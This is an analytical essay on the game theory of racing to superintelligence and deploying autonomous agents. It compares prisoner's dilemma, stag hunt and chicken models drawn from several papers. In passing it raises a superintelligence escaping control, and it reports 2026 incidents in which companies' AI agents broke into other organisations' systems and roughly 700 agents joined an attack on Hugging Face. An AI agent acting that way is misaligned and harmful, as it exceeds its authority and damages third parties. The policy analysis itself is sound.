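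If both are true, racing is dangerous even for the state that expects to win. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps by striking data centres. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. Even if it didn't escape, the few people who commanded it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end liberal democracy in the United States. So each state should prefer that nobody builds such a system, and should build one only if it expects the other to.

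This is a good reply to someone who wants to race only for security. If neither state builds superintelligence, neither has a superintelligent enemy to defend against, so winning exposes a state to all of these dangers without protecting it from anything. The reply is weaker against a government that also wants wealth, new medicines or power over others, because that government has to weigh the dangers against those benefits, and the size of the risk matters after all.

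Calling the race a stag hunt also leaves open how much trust the two states need. The paper's illustrative table gives a state 10 if both restrain, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it restrains alone. The printed table fits the argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell. With these payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is greater than one in nine, even if it thinks the rival will probably defect.

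An example elsewhere in the same paper points the other way. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance. This is still a stag hunt, because the United States would rather hold back if China did too, but it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would.

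*The Manhattan Trap* is only partly right that the confidence required falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a mutual race, and that verification can therefore be far from perfect. Suppose each state discovers that its rival's project would do it 5 more units of damage, whether or not it has a project of its own. In the illustrative table, P falls from 1 to −4 and S from 0 to −5. Mutual restraint is now 14 better than a mutual race, up from 9, but the threshold is still one ninth. It would fall only if racing became more dangerous for the state that races, for example because its data centres became targets.

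The paper's case for verification is also specific to superintelligence. It argues that a treaty works best when inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from ordinary civilian work and can check it without learning military secrets. A project to build superintelligence would probably need enormous data centres, which a rival could see. The paper considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look almost the same and both will be widespread. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a limit on autonomy. The same model on the same computers can draft an order for an officer to sign or carry it out unsigned, and satellite images would not show which it was doing. So even if two states would each limit their agents' autonomy if the other did, they may struggle to become confident enough to do it.

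### Two thresholds instead of one

In Roussel and colleagues' model, as in the variation on RAND's model above, the winner's caution affects the outcome. A state that pauses still pursues superintelligence but slows down to make its work as safe as possible, and it may still get there first.

A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both states C, whoever causes it. A state's expected payoff, in the winner-takes-all case, is:

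(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] − (chance of losing) × (1 − s′)C

Here s is the probability that the state's own system is safe if that state wins, and s′ is the probability that its rival's system is safe if the rival wins. Each probability is 1 if the state building the system pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

In the model, the chance of winning depends on each state's capability, on whether it races and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one of them races while the other pauses, the one that races wins about 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1. The table shows the resulting payoffs.

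| C | R | T | S | P | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Stag hunt | 79% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Stag hunt | 48% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony | not needed |

The game changes as a catastrophe becomes worse relative to the benefit of a safe win. Once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a state no longer wants to break a mutual pause. At about 8.9 times, a state does best to pause even if its rival races.

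That second threshold has no counterpart in RAND's model. When both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, it still wins about 18 per cent of the time, and no catastrophe occurs in those cases, so the overall risk falls to about 12.3 per cent. This reduction is small and the pausing state is much less likely to win, but pausing is still the better choice if C is large enough.

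These thresholds depend a lot on the assumptions. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, luck matters more and cutting corners helps less, so the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15 per cent risk matters even more. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which, they report, 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. A government that expected the same speed advantage from racing but put the risk at 5 per cent would break a mutual pause unless a catastrophe was at least about 6.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. At 1 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad.

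Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to expect more harm from losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November; and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. These examples show that concern has spread. But a government gives up little by signing a declaration, so they don't show that any government thinks the danger is large enough to justify giving up a lead.

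### If the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest argument against expecting a stag hunt to end well. In Tan's model, rivals choose when to deploy AGI. The first to succeed gains dominance, the second gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe would hit both. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, so a larger danger doesn't slow the race. Instead, it widens the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

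The same cancellation explains why, in RAND's example, a country whose rival accelerates gains 16 by accelerating too, however large c is.

Tan explains the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues as one about timing. In the RAND model, countries choose before the race begins, when each can still hope that the other will hold back, while in Tan's they are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. On this account, the two models are compatible. Tan's describes countries stuck in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, where fear of the catastrophe gives neither side a reason to stop first. Whether both would stop if each could see the other stopping depends instead on how R, the payoff when both stop, compares with T, the payoff from racing while the other stops. The catastrophe doesn't cancel out of that comparison.

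The argument also depends on the second mover facing the same danger whatever it does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses reduces the danger slightly because it might still win, so a large enough C does make it pause. Tan's case is therefore strongest when a pause means certain defeat, and weaker when the leader is unsure of winning.

Tan expects "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of the worst, to have no deterrent effect because the winner would still take everything. Tan proposes changing the payoffs directly, for example by making whoever deploys an unsafe system privately liable for up to twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player. Tan admits that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but thinks the threat would still deter because a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be small or total. This may work for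 companies, but it is hard to see who would impose the penalty on states.

The other remedy is to share the prize. In RAND's example with c at 10, if the winner had to give 20 of its 100 to the loser, the winner would get 80 and the loser 40. Accelerating alone would then improve a country's prospects by only 8, which is less than c, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. But the promise has to bind a state that has just become dominant. A country that doubted the winner would share would still value second place at 20.

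### Who would still see a prisoner's dilemma?

A government can read all of these models and, without contradicting them, conclude that it faces a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the risk is low or the prize is very large. In RAND's example with c at 25, raising A from 100 to anything above 145 restores the prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high value for A. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it, which would keep c low.

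These two attitudes are in tension. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to expect a decisive prize from building it, so both sides of RAND's test should be small. To see a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence, a government must believe that the system would be powerful enough to dominate a nuclear-armed rival but unlikely to escape control. A government could believe both, for instance if it trusts its own engineers, but this view is more specific than general scepticism about AI.

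Rivals may also see the risk differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, which they list as a limitation of their model. If one country thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 25, the first accelerates whatever the second does. The second accelerates too if it knows what the first believes.

Restraint can fail even if both governments are worried, because neither knows how worried the other is. Suppose each estimates c at 25 but is unsure whether its rival's estimate is 25 or 10. A rival with the lower estimate will certainly accelerate. If each thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to be worried, both can hold back, because 70 per cent is above the threshold of 64. If each puts the likelihood at 60 per cent, both accelerate, although both would rather have paused and each thinks the other probably would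 too.

Evidence that persuades both sides of the danger can therefore make a pause possible, but techniques that reduce the danger can rule one out. Rendall and colleagues want states to share safety research even with rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research cut c from 25 to 10, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma and a stable pause would no longer be possible. Two countries that were going to race anyway would get 50 each instead of 35, while two that would have paused would get 50 instead of 60. Sharing still looks like the better choice, because a pause is far from certain.

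### Those who see no dilemma at all

Some people oppose a pause because they think racing is simply better. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium would delay innovation and "hand an enormous advantage to China". The warning about China concerns a one-sided pause. A state loses by pausing while its rival races in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a deadlock, so that part of the warning doesn't show which game the states are in.

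The complaint about innovation raises the possibility that both states would be better off racing than pausing together. In RAND's model this happens only if c is negative, meaning that dangerous AGI would benefit everyone, which Abraham and colleagues find implausible. But acceleration also brings AGI sooner. Suppose each country expects 10 in harm from acceleration and values having new medicines and higher incomes a few years earlier at 15. Mutual acceleration is then worth 65 to each and a mutual pause 60. This is a deadlock, and neither government would have any reason to negotiate.

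That view is coherent, but its weak point is its estimate of harm. Human extinction would permanently end the benefits that delay would only postpone. Racing is therefore the better choice only if it adds very little risk, or if governments care much more about people alive now than about those who come after.

### Would the winner really dominate?

In most of these models, the winner gains a large advantage, but Rendall and colleagues collect reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent in ways even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Others, including Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in a 2025 paper, have argued that spies could steal enough to make any lead short-lived.

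In RAND's terms, espionage raises B, because the second country soon has much of what the first one has. This reduces both the temptation to race and the penalty for holding back. If B rises from 20 to 60, accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by 8 instead of 16. The game is then a stag hunt even when c is 10, and when c is 25 the trust threshold falls from 64 to 32 per cent.

But the same doubts weaken part of the case in *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that racing risks war because superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage. If superintelligence would not let one state disarm another, a rival has less reason to bomb the project, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less rewarding. Both states would still risk losing control of the AI. The doubts therefore support the stag hunt most clearly for those who think the main risk comes from the AI and not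 from the other country.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. The plan is the company's rather than the Chinese government's, but the US government may not distinguish between the two.

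A mistake about China's intentions could start a race in a stag hunt, but it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States would race whatever it believed. With RAND's numbers and c at 25, an American government that thought China only 50 per cent likely to hold back would accelerate, and a Chinese government that had been holding back would then do better to accelerate too.

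## When would the contest be a game of chicken?

In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a government that is sure its rival will race does best to race too. In chicken, it does best to hold back, because a second racer would make a tolerable danger intolerable. The contest is chicken only if a government that deploys agents alone gains more from them than it loses, and a government whose rival has already deployed would lose more by joining in than by being left behind.

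In the hosting companies' stag hunt, deploying first is worth 4 million dollars and deploying second is worth 6 million, before harm. For the game to be chicken, the harm from deploying would have to cost the first company less than 4 million and the second more than 6 million. Ordinary mistakes don't create that difference, since a wrong repair on B's servers costs B the same whether or not A's agents are running. So unless deploying first is worth more than deploying second, the game is chicken only if each company's agents do it more harm when the other's are also running.

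### Why models of the race between states leave it out

RAND's model can't produce a game of chicken at any parameter values, because one country accelerating is enough to impose the full cost, c, on both. Once its rival has accelerated, a country can't avoid any of that harm by holding back.

In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues list conditions for chicken that they call generally unrealistic, but these conditions don't produce chicken. They all require the slower country to be more likely to win. One combination also requires second place to be worth more than first, in which case a country would accelerate in order to come second. The other requires the cost of acceleration to be negative. Opposite choices can then be stable, but the worst outcome is mutual restraint, whereas in chicken it would be mutual acceleration.

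Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost as a limitation and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries made catastrophe more likely than one did. The table shows by how much, using the earlier example in which acceleration improves a country's prospects by 16.

| Harm to each if one accelerates | Harm to each if both do | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
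| 10 | 20 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 30 | Chicken |

Even doubling the harm is not enough to make the contest a game of chicken. For that, the first country to accelerate must add less than 16 in harm, and the second must add more than 16. If the two projects could fail independently, the second would add slightly less danger than the first, because a catastrophe can happen only once.

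Each racer would therefore have to make the other more dangerous. That could happen if two countries in a close race took safety shortcuts that neither would take against a cautious rival. It is less clear whether the risk of war has this effect. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) counts conflict between great powers among the dangers of racing, but the attack it warns of would come from a state that expects to lose, and a single country racing alone could provoke it.

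In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the first state to race adds most of the risk of catastrophe. When the rivals are equal and σ is 0.1, the first racer adds about 12.3 percentage points and the second only 2.7, because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The formulas in their appendix imply that a state willing to race against a pausing rival will always race against a racing one, provided it considers catastrophe at all undesirable, so the contest cannot be a game of chicken.

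The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* reaches the same result by treating defeat as worse. It describes two governments that know AGI is unsafe but race because "the fear of the other side getting it first is higher". If losing the race is as bad as ruin, giving way can't be better than a mutual race, however dangerous that race is. The game can be chicken only if the loser survives. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would let one state disarm another can believe the loser would survive, but the same doubt makes winning less attractive.

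It is hard to find anyone who argues that the AI race as a whole is a game of chicken. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* leaves the question open because the payoffs determine which game two AI powers play. The benchmark by Cobben and colleagues contains 379 chicken scenarios, compared with 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. But a language model wrote each scenario to fit an assigned game, so the counts are weak evidence of how common chicken really is.

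The phrase "global Russian roulette", which Rendall and colleagues quote from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a different danger from chicken, because each player in Russian roulette runs its own risk of disaster whatever the others do, while disaster in chicken happens only if neither player gives way.

### Where the second deployer might do most of the damage

Agents from rival companies might clash. A thousand agents at company A form about half a million pairs, and the agents in any pair might undo each other's work. If company B adds a thousand of its own, they form another half a million pairs among themselves and a million with A's. Suppose every pair is equally likely to clash and the companies evenly split the harm from clashes between their agents. B then bears twice the harm that A bore when it was alone.

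If A's harm from deploying alone were 3.5 million, B would bear 7 million in harm by deploying too. That is more than the 6 million B would gain, so the game would be chicken. This is true only in the narrow range where A's harm from deploying alone is between 3 million and 4 million. Below that range, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and above it, neither company would deploy.

There is little evidence of such clashes between companies. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and PocketOS, each company's own agents caused the damage, and rivals' agents did not contribute. All of the roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face were OpenAI's, which suggests that harm from agents acting together can begin with the first company to deploy them.

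Two companies' agents might also fail on the same day because both run on the same model. This would be worse for the public, which would have no working host, but it could be better for the companies, because customers are less likely to leave a host whose competitor is also down. Shared failures therefore make a second deployer less likely to hold back.

Automated military systems are a more plausible case. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model of an ordinary nuclear arms race. A country loses 1 by building weapons, and if it builds alone, it takes 2 from its opponent. Building alone is therefore worth 1, being the only country without weapons is worth −2, and a standoff in which both build is worth −1 to each. These payoffs make the arms race a prisoner's dilemma. If the standoff also carried more than 1 in expected harm from accidental war, it would be worse than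 being the only unarmed country, and the game would be chicken.

Automation could add that harm. Rendall and colleagues warn that it shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and that a country could enter a confrontation unaware that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. If only one side has automated its response, officials on the other side can still wait for a second report before they act. That last pause disappears when the second country automates too, which is the kind of steep rise in harm required for a game of chicken.

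But a single automated system could also start a war after a false alarm, so some of the harm arises even if only one side automates. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state may regard being left behind as worse than a more dangerous standoff. The case rests on reasoning about crises and on precedents such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a nuclear launch. Neither measures how much more dangerous two automated forces are than one.

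The third candidate is a market with room for one risky provider but not two. For example, regulators might allow one hosting company to let agents install repairs but ban the practice once a second company copied it. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls AI development. But a backlash can follow the first company's first accident. If it hurts every hosting company, a second company has little reason to hold back, because the first deployment has already done the damage.

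Events so far count against this case. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling agents after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI defended itself by saying that every major laboratory had the same problem.

A market can also be too small for two providers even if the agents pose no danger. If two sellers would cut prices until neither recovered its costs, the second does better to stay out. This is most likely for newcomers, which have no customers to lose. An established laboratory that sold only tools would risk losing its customers, so it has more reason to follow a rival into selling agents.

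### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

One state may pause while the other races even though the game is not chicken. This happens in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where one state is well ahead. Suppose its lead in capability, Δ, is 0.3, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes the whole prize (W = 1). The leader then wins 95 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice, and still wins 82 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races.

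The payoffs in the next table come from the appendix's formulas with C = 2, which means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.10 |
| Leader races | 0.54, −0.29 | 0.51, −0.26 |

The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, because the leader is likely to win anyway and hurrying would only add a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The laggard always does better by racing. Against a pausing leader, racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent, and a state that expects to lose has little to protect by being careful.

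This result holds for every C from 0 to about 3.9. When C is 0, the leader only slightly prefers to pause. Against a racing laggard, pausing is worth 0.818 to the leader and racing is worth 0.810. The leader still loses the prize if a system fails, even if the catastrophe does no further harm. When C is above about 3.9, the laggard pauses as well.

A smaller lead changes the leader's behaviour. With Δ at 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. If C is below about 1.4, the leader races when the laggard does. The outcome in which one state shows restraint and the other races occurs only when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

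Chicken has a second equilibrium in which the two sides swap roles, but Subversion has only one equilibrium. An observer who saw one state pause and the other race could tell the games apart only by learning what each would do if the other changed course. If the racing state stopped, the pausing state would race in chicken, but in Subversion, where the pausing state is the leader, it would go on pausing. Two states playing chicken need a way to settle which of them gives way. In Subversion the leader will pause anyway, so the remedy is to make the prize less tempting to the laggard. If the loser of a safe race kept 30 per cent of the prize, the laggard would pause once C passed about 2.5 instead of 3.9.

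### Who gives way?

In chicken, each side wants the other to hold back, but the equilibria don't determine which one will. A player should deploy only if it thinks the probability that its rival will deploy is below (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)]. With the original chicken payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0), that limit is one half.

Suppose a crash would be worth −10 to A but still 0 to B. A's limit falls to one in twelve, while B's stays at one half. If each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will deploy, B deploys and A holds back because it has more to lose from a crash.

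A game of chicken rewards a government for seeming unafraid. If a government says it dreads losing control of AI, a rival in a stag hunt is reassured that the government wants restraint, but a rival in chicken learns that it can safely go ahead. An official who dismisses the danger may be bluffing or sincere, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The other way to win is to commit first, publicly and in a way that is hard to undo. If A does this by deploying, B gets 1 by holding back or 0 by deploying too, so B holds back and A gets 4. If both sides commit to deploying before either learns of the other's decision, both get 0.

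Autonomous systems can serve as commitments. A state that has handed its response to a machine can't easily give way in a crisis, and a rival that knows this has a reason to back down. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help them coerce rivals as well as cooperate. This gives a state a reason to want autonomous systems even if they make worse decisions than its officers would. But the strategy works only if one side uses it, because two states that had both given up the ability to stop would have no way out of a crisis.

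Promises to hold back can also make a crash more likely. Cobben and colleagues had AI models play their chicken scenarios after adding an exchange of messages or a contract. Mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that were told the other party would swerve often went straight.

### Public commitments to race

American officials have made many statements that could work as commitments. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump says that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, a 2024 essay by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner came closer to the logic of chicken. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely for a lead, then use that lead to oversee an international safety regime.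 The plan works only if China gives way when it sees that it is behind.

The effect of such an announcement depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, because the rival was going to deploy anyway. In a stag hunt it leads a rival that would have held back to deploy, and with the payoffs used earlier each side gets 1 instead of 3. In chicken the rival holds back and the announcing side gets 4. Suppose a government could count on mutual restraint if it made no announcement, and thinks the game is either a stag hunt or chicken. It should then announce a race only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the game is chicken.

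Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues, a group that includes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, add that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted. If they are right, public commitments to race bring about the competition they were supposed to discourage.

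Fernández Domingos and Han found in an experiment that once one competitor acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so, even at substantial risk to itself. This is further evidence against chicken, but it is limited because no level of risk in their model produces that game. Following an unsafe rival was often the better reply, so the participants' behaviour doesn't show what people would do in chicken, where following is the worse reply.

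The American commitment is also easy to reverse. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed some of Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China. A government determined to win whatever the consequences would be unlikely to do that. Spending on data centres is harder to take back than a speech, but it commits a country only to having the computers. Those computers can also run tools that draft work for people to approve, so building them doesn't show a rival that the country has ruled out restraint on autonomy.

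### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The state can stop or continue, and a rival can attack or back down. This resembles brinkmanship, because each side wants the other to yield and war could follow if neither does.

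That game is separate from the choice between racing and restraint, but it can change the payoffs of that choice. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate RAND's model, and c at 10, a country gains 6 by breaking a mutual pause. If the country saw even a 7 per cent chance of a retaliatory attack that would reduce its payoff by 100, the expected loss would exceed the gain, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. A threat can therefore support restraint even when the targeted state thinks the threat is probably a bluff.

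Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible even to that extent. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to take such a risk. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so the two sides might disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line. Rendall and colleagues still think an attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

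That precedent shows how dangerous brinkmanship can be. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). His estimate was a guess about a single crisis, but it is at least twice the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assign to the AI race. A threat that prevented the race by creating a danger that large could leave both countries less safe.

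A threat must also come with a promise to leave the other state alone if it stops. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most growth. But sabotage is each side's dominant strategy, so each state sabotages its rival whether or not the rival cooperates. Because stopping would not protect a state from sabotage in this model, neither side has a reason to give way.

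## Can rivals hold back when the choice is repeated?

In most of the models so far, each player chooses once. But a hosting company that keeps its engineers in charge this year can watch what its competitor does and let agents take over next year. It can therefore threaten to deploy agents permanently if its competitor ever deploys them.

### Restraint backed by a threat

Suppose the two companies face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 every year. Both hold back until one of them deploys, and after that both deploy forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If neither company breaks the arrangement, each gets 3 a year. A company that breaks it gets 4 that year and 1 in every later year.

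Let δ be what a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 because companies are impatient and the game may end before then. Holding back forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), and breaking the arrangement is worth 4 + δ / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if δ is one third or more. For any prisoner's dilemma, the minimum δ is (T − R) / (T − P).

The threat is believable because deploying is the best reply to a rival that deploys. But both companies would gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep to the arrangement. The threat fails if everyone knows which year will be the last. Nothing can deter a company in that year, so both deploy. They then have nothing to lose by deploying the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Abraham and colleagues explain that restraint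 is possible only if the game goes on forever or nobody knows when it will end.

The harm that agents do to the other company deters nobody in a single round, but it does deter in a repeated game, because a company that holds back this year avoids provoking its rival into deploying agents. With the hosting companies' payoffs, the minimum δ is (G − h) / (G − J + k). In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where G is 4, J is 1, h is 1 and k is 3, δ must be at least one half. If the agents did ten times as much harm to the other company, raising k to 30, the minimum would fall to one eleventh.

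In a deadlock, the threat is useless, because "deploy and we will both deploy forever" is an attractive offer.

### Events that end the game

A grim trigger works only if the injured side can still punish. Deploying first might give a company a permanent lead, with a payoff of 4 every year whatever its rival does. If δ is 0.9, restraint can last only if the chance of such a lead is below about 63 per cent. That limit rises only to two thirds for companies that care as much about the distant future as about today. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle its contest with a rival has little reason to fear retaliation.

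A catastrophe also ends the game. If a breach might cause one, the harm the defector would bear deters it, but this would be true in a single round too. If the catastrophe might come from somewhere else, such as a third laboratory, restraint becomes harder because each side has less of a future to protect, which lowers δ.

Abraham and colleagues build this kind of ending into a repeated version of their model. In each round, there is a probability p that neither country develops AGI and the race continues. Otherwise one develops it, both receive the single-round model's payoffs, and the game ends.

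While the race continues, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F. Under a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline if

c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The right-hand side is what a country gains in the round when it breaks the arrangement, and the left-hand side is what it loses because both countries then accelerate for the rest of the race. The table uses the earlier numbers that made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3, c = 10).

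| Interim returns | C | D | F | Restraint holds if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 37.5% |
| Mutual restraint pays more | 2 | 1 | 3 | above about 38% |
| Mutual acceleration pays more | 1 | 2 | 3 | between about 46% and 88% |

Even without interim returns, the threat of retaliation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable. A country that breaks the arrangement improves its odds for only one round. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, its rival accelerates too, and the country that broke the arrangement faces the harm of 10 with no advantage.

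In the last row, until AGI arrives, the countries would rather both accelerate than both hold back. Restraint lasts only if AGI is neither very near nor very distant. If it is very near, each country is tempted to break away for the prize, and if it is very distant, years of higher returns outweigh a catastrophe at the end. This row may be the most realistic for autonomous agents, because the companies and ministries that use them expect to benefit every year.

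A round in this model lasts as long as it takes to discover a breach and respond. Suppose AGI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving within a year and there are no interim returns. If discovery and response take a year, p, the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of the round, is 30 per cent and restraint fails. If they take six months, p is about 55 per cent and restraint holds.

Oddly, p stays the same in the model whether or not the countries accelerate. Acceleration changes who is likely to win but doesn't bring AGI any closer. If it did, a country that broke the arrangement would have a better chance of finishing before its rival could respond.

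### Two firms that set their own speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses continuous time instead of rounds. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

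A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The danger may grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up. "Pacing" means advancing at speed g to stay exactly level with safety.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace. Two racing firms therefore multiply their profits by about 2.7 in one unit of time.

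Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety threshold would be worth the same as under the actual rate, which may rise. They compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, here 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
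- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

The lower cutoff is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because a firm that slows alone loses the benefit of its own progress and still bears all the harm from its rival's.

To see which games these are, suppose first that each firm had to choose at the start whether to race or pace permanently. The table assumes a constant hazard and uses the discount rate of 3 from the paper's examples. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial profit rate.

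| Effective hazard | R (both pace) | T (race alone) | S (pace alone) | P (both race) | Game if choices are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.43 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.31 | Stag hunt |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so this is a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Threats don't help them hold back, because a firm level with its rival can secure at least the racing payoff whatever the rival does. The firms would still prefer to race at a hazard just under 0.5, where the chance of disaster in each unit of time is 39 per cent. If racing added 20 percentage points a year to profit growth, they would race whenever the yearly chance of disaster was below roughly 18 per cent.

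A race can look like a deadlock in any one round but be a dilemma overall. In the race studied by Fernández Domingos and Han, a single round is a deadlock because two players who both choose Unsafe get 2 each, while two who both choose Safe get 1 each. But a large enough risk of a setback makes the race as a whole a dilemma. A company that reviewed its agents' results one quarter at a time could mistake such a dilemma for a deadlock.

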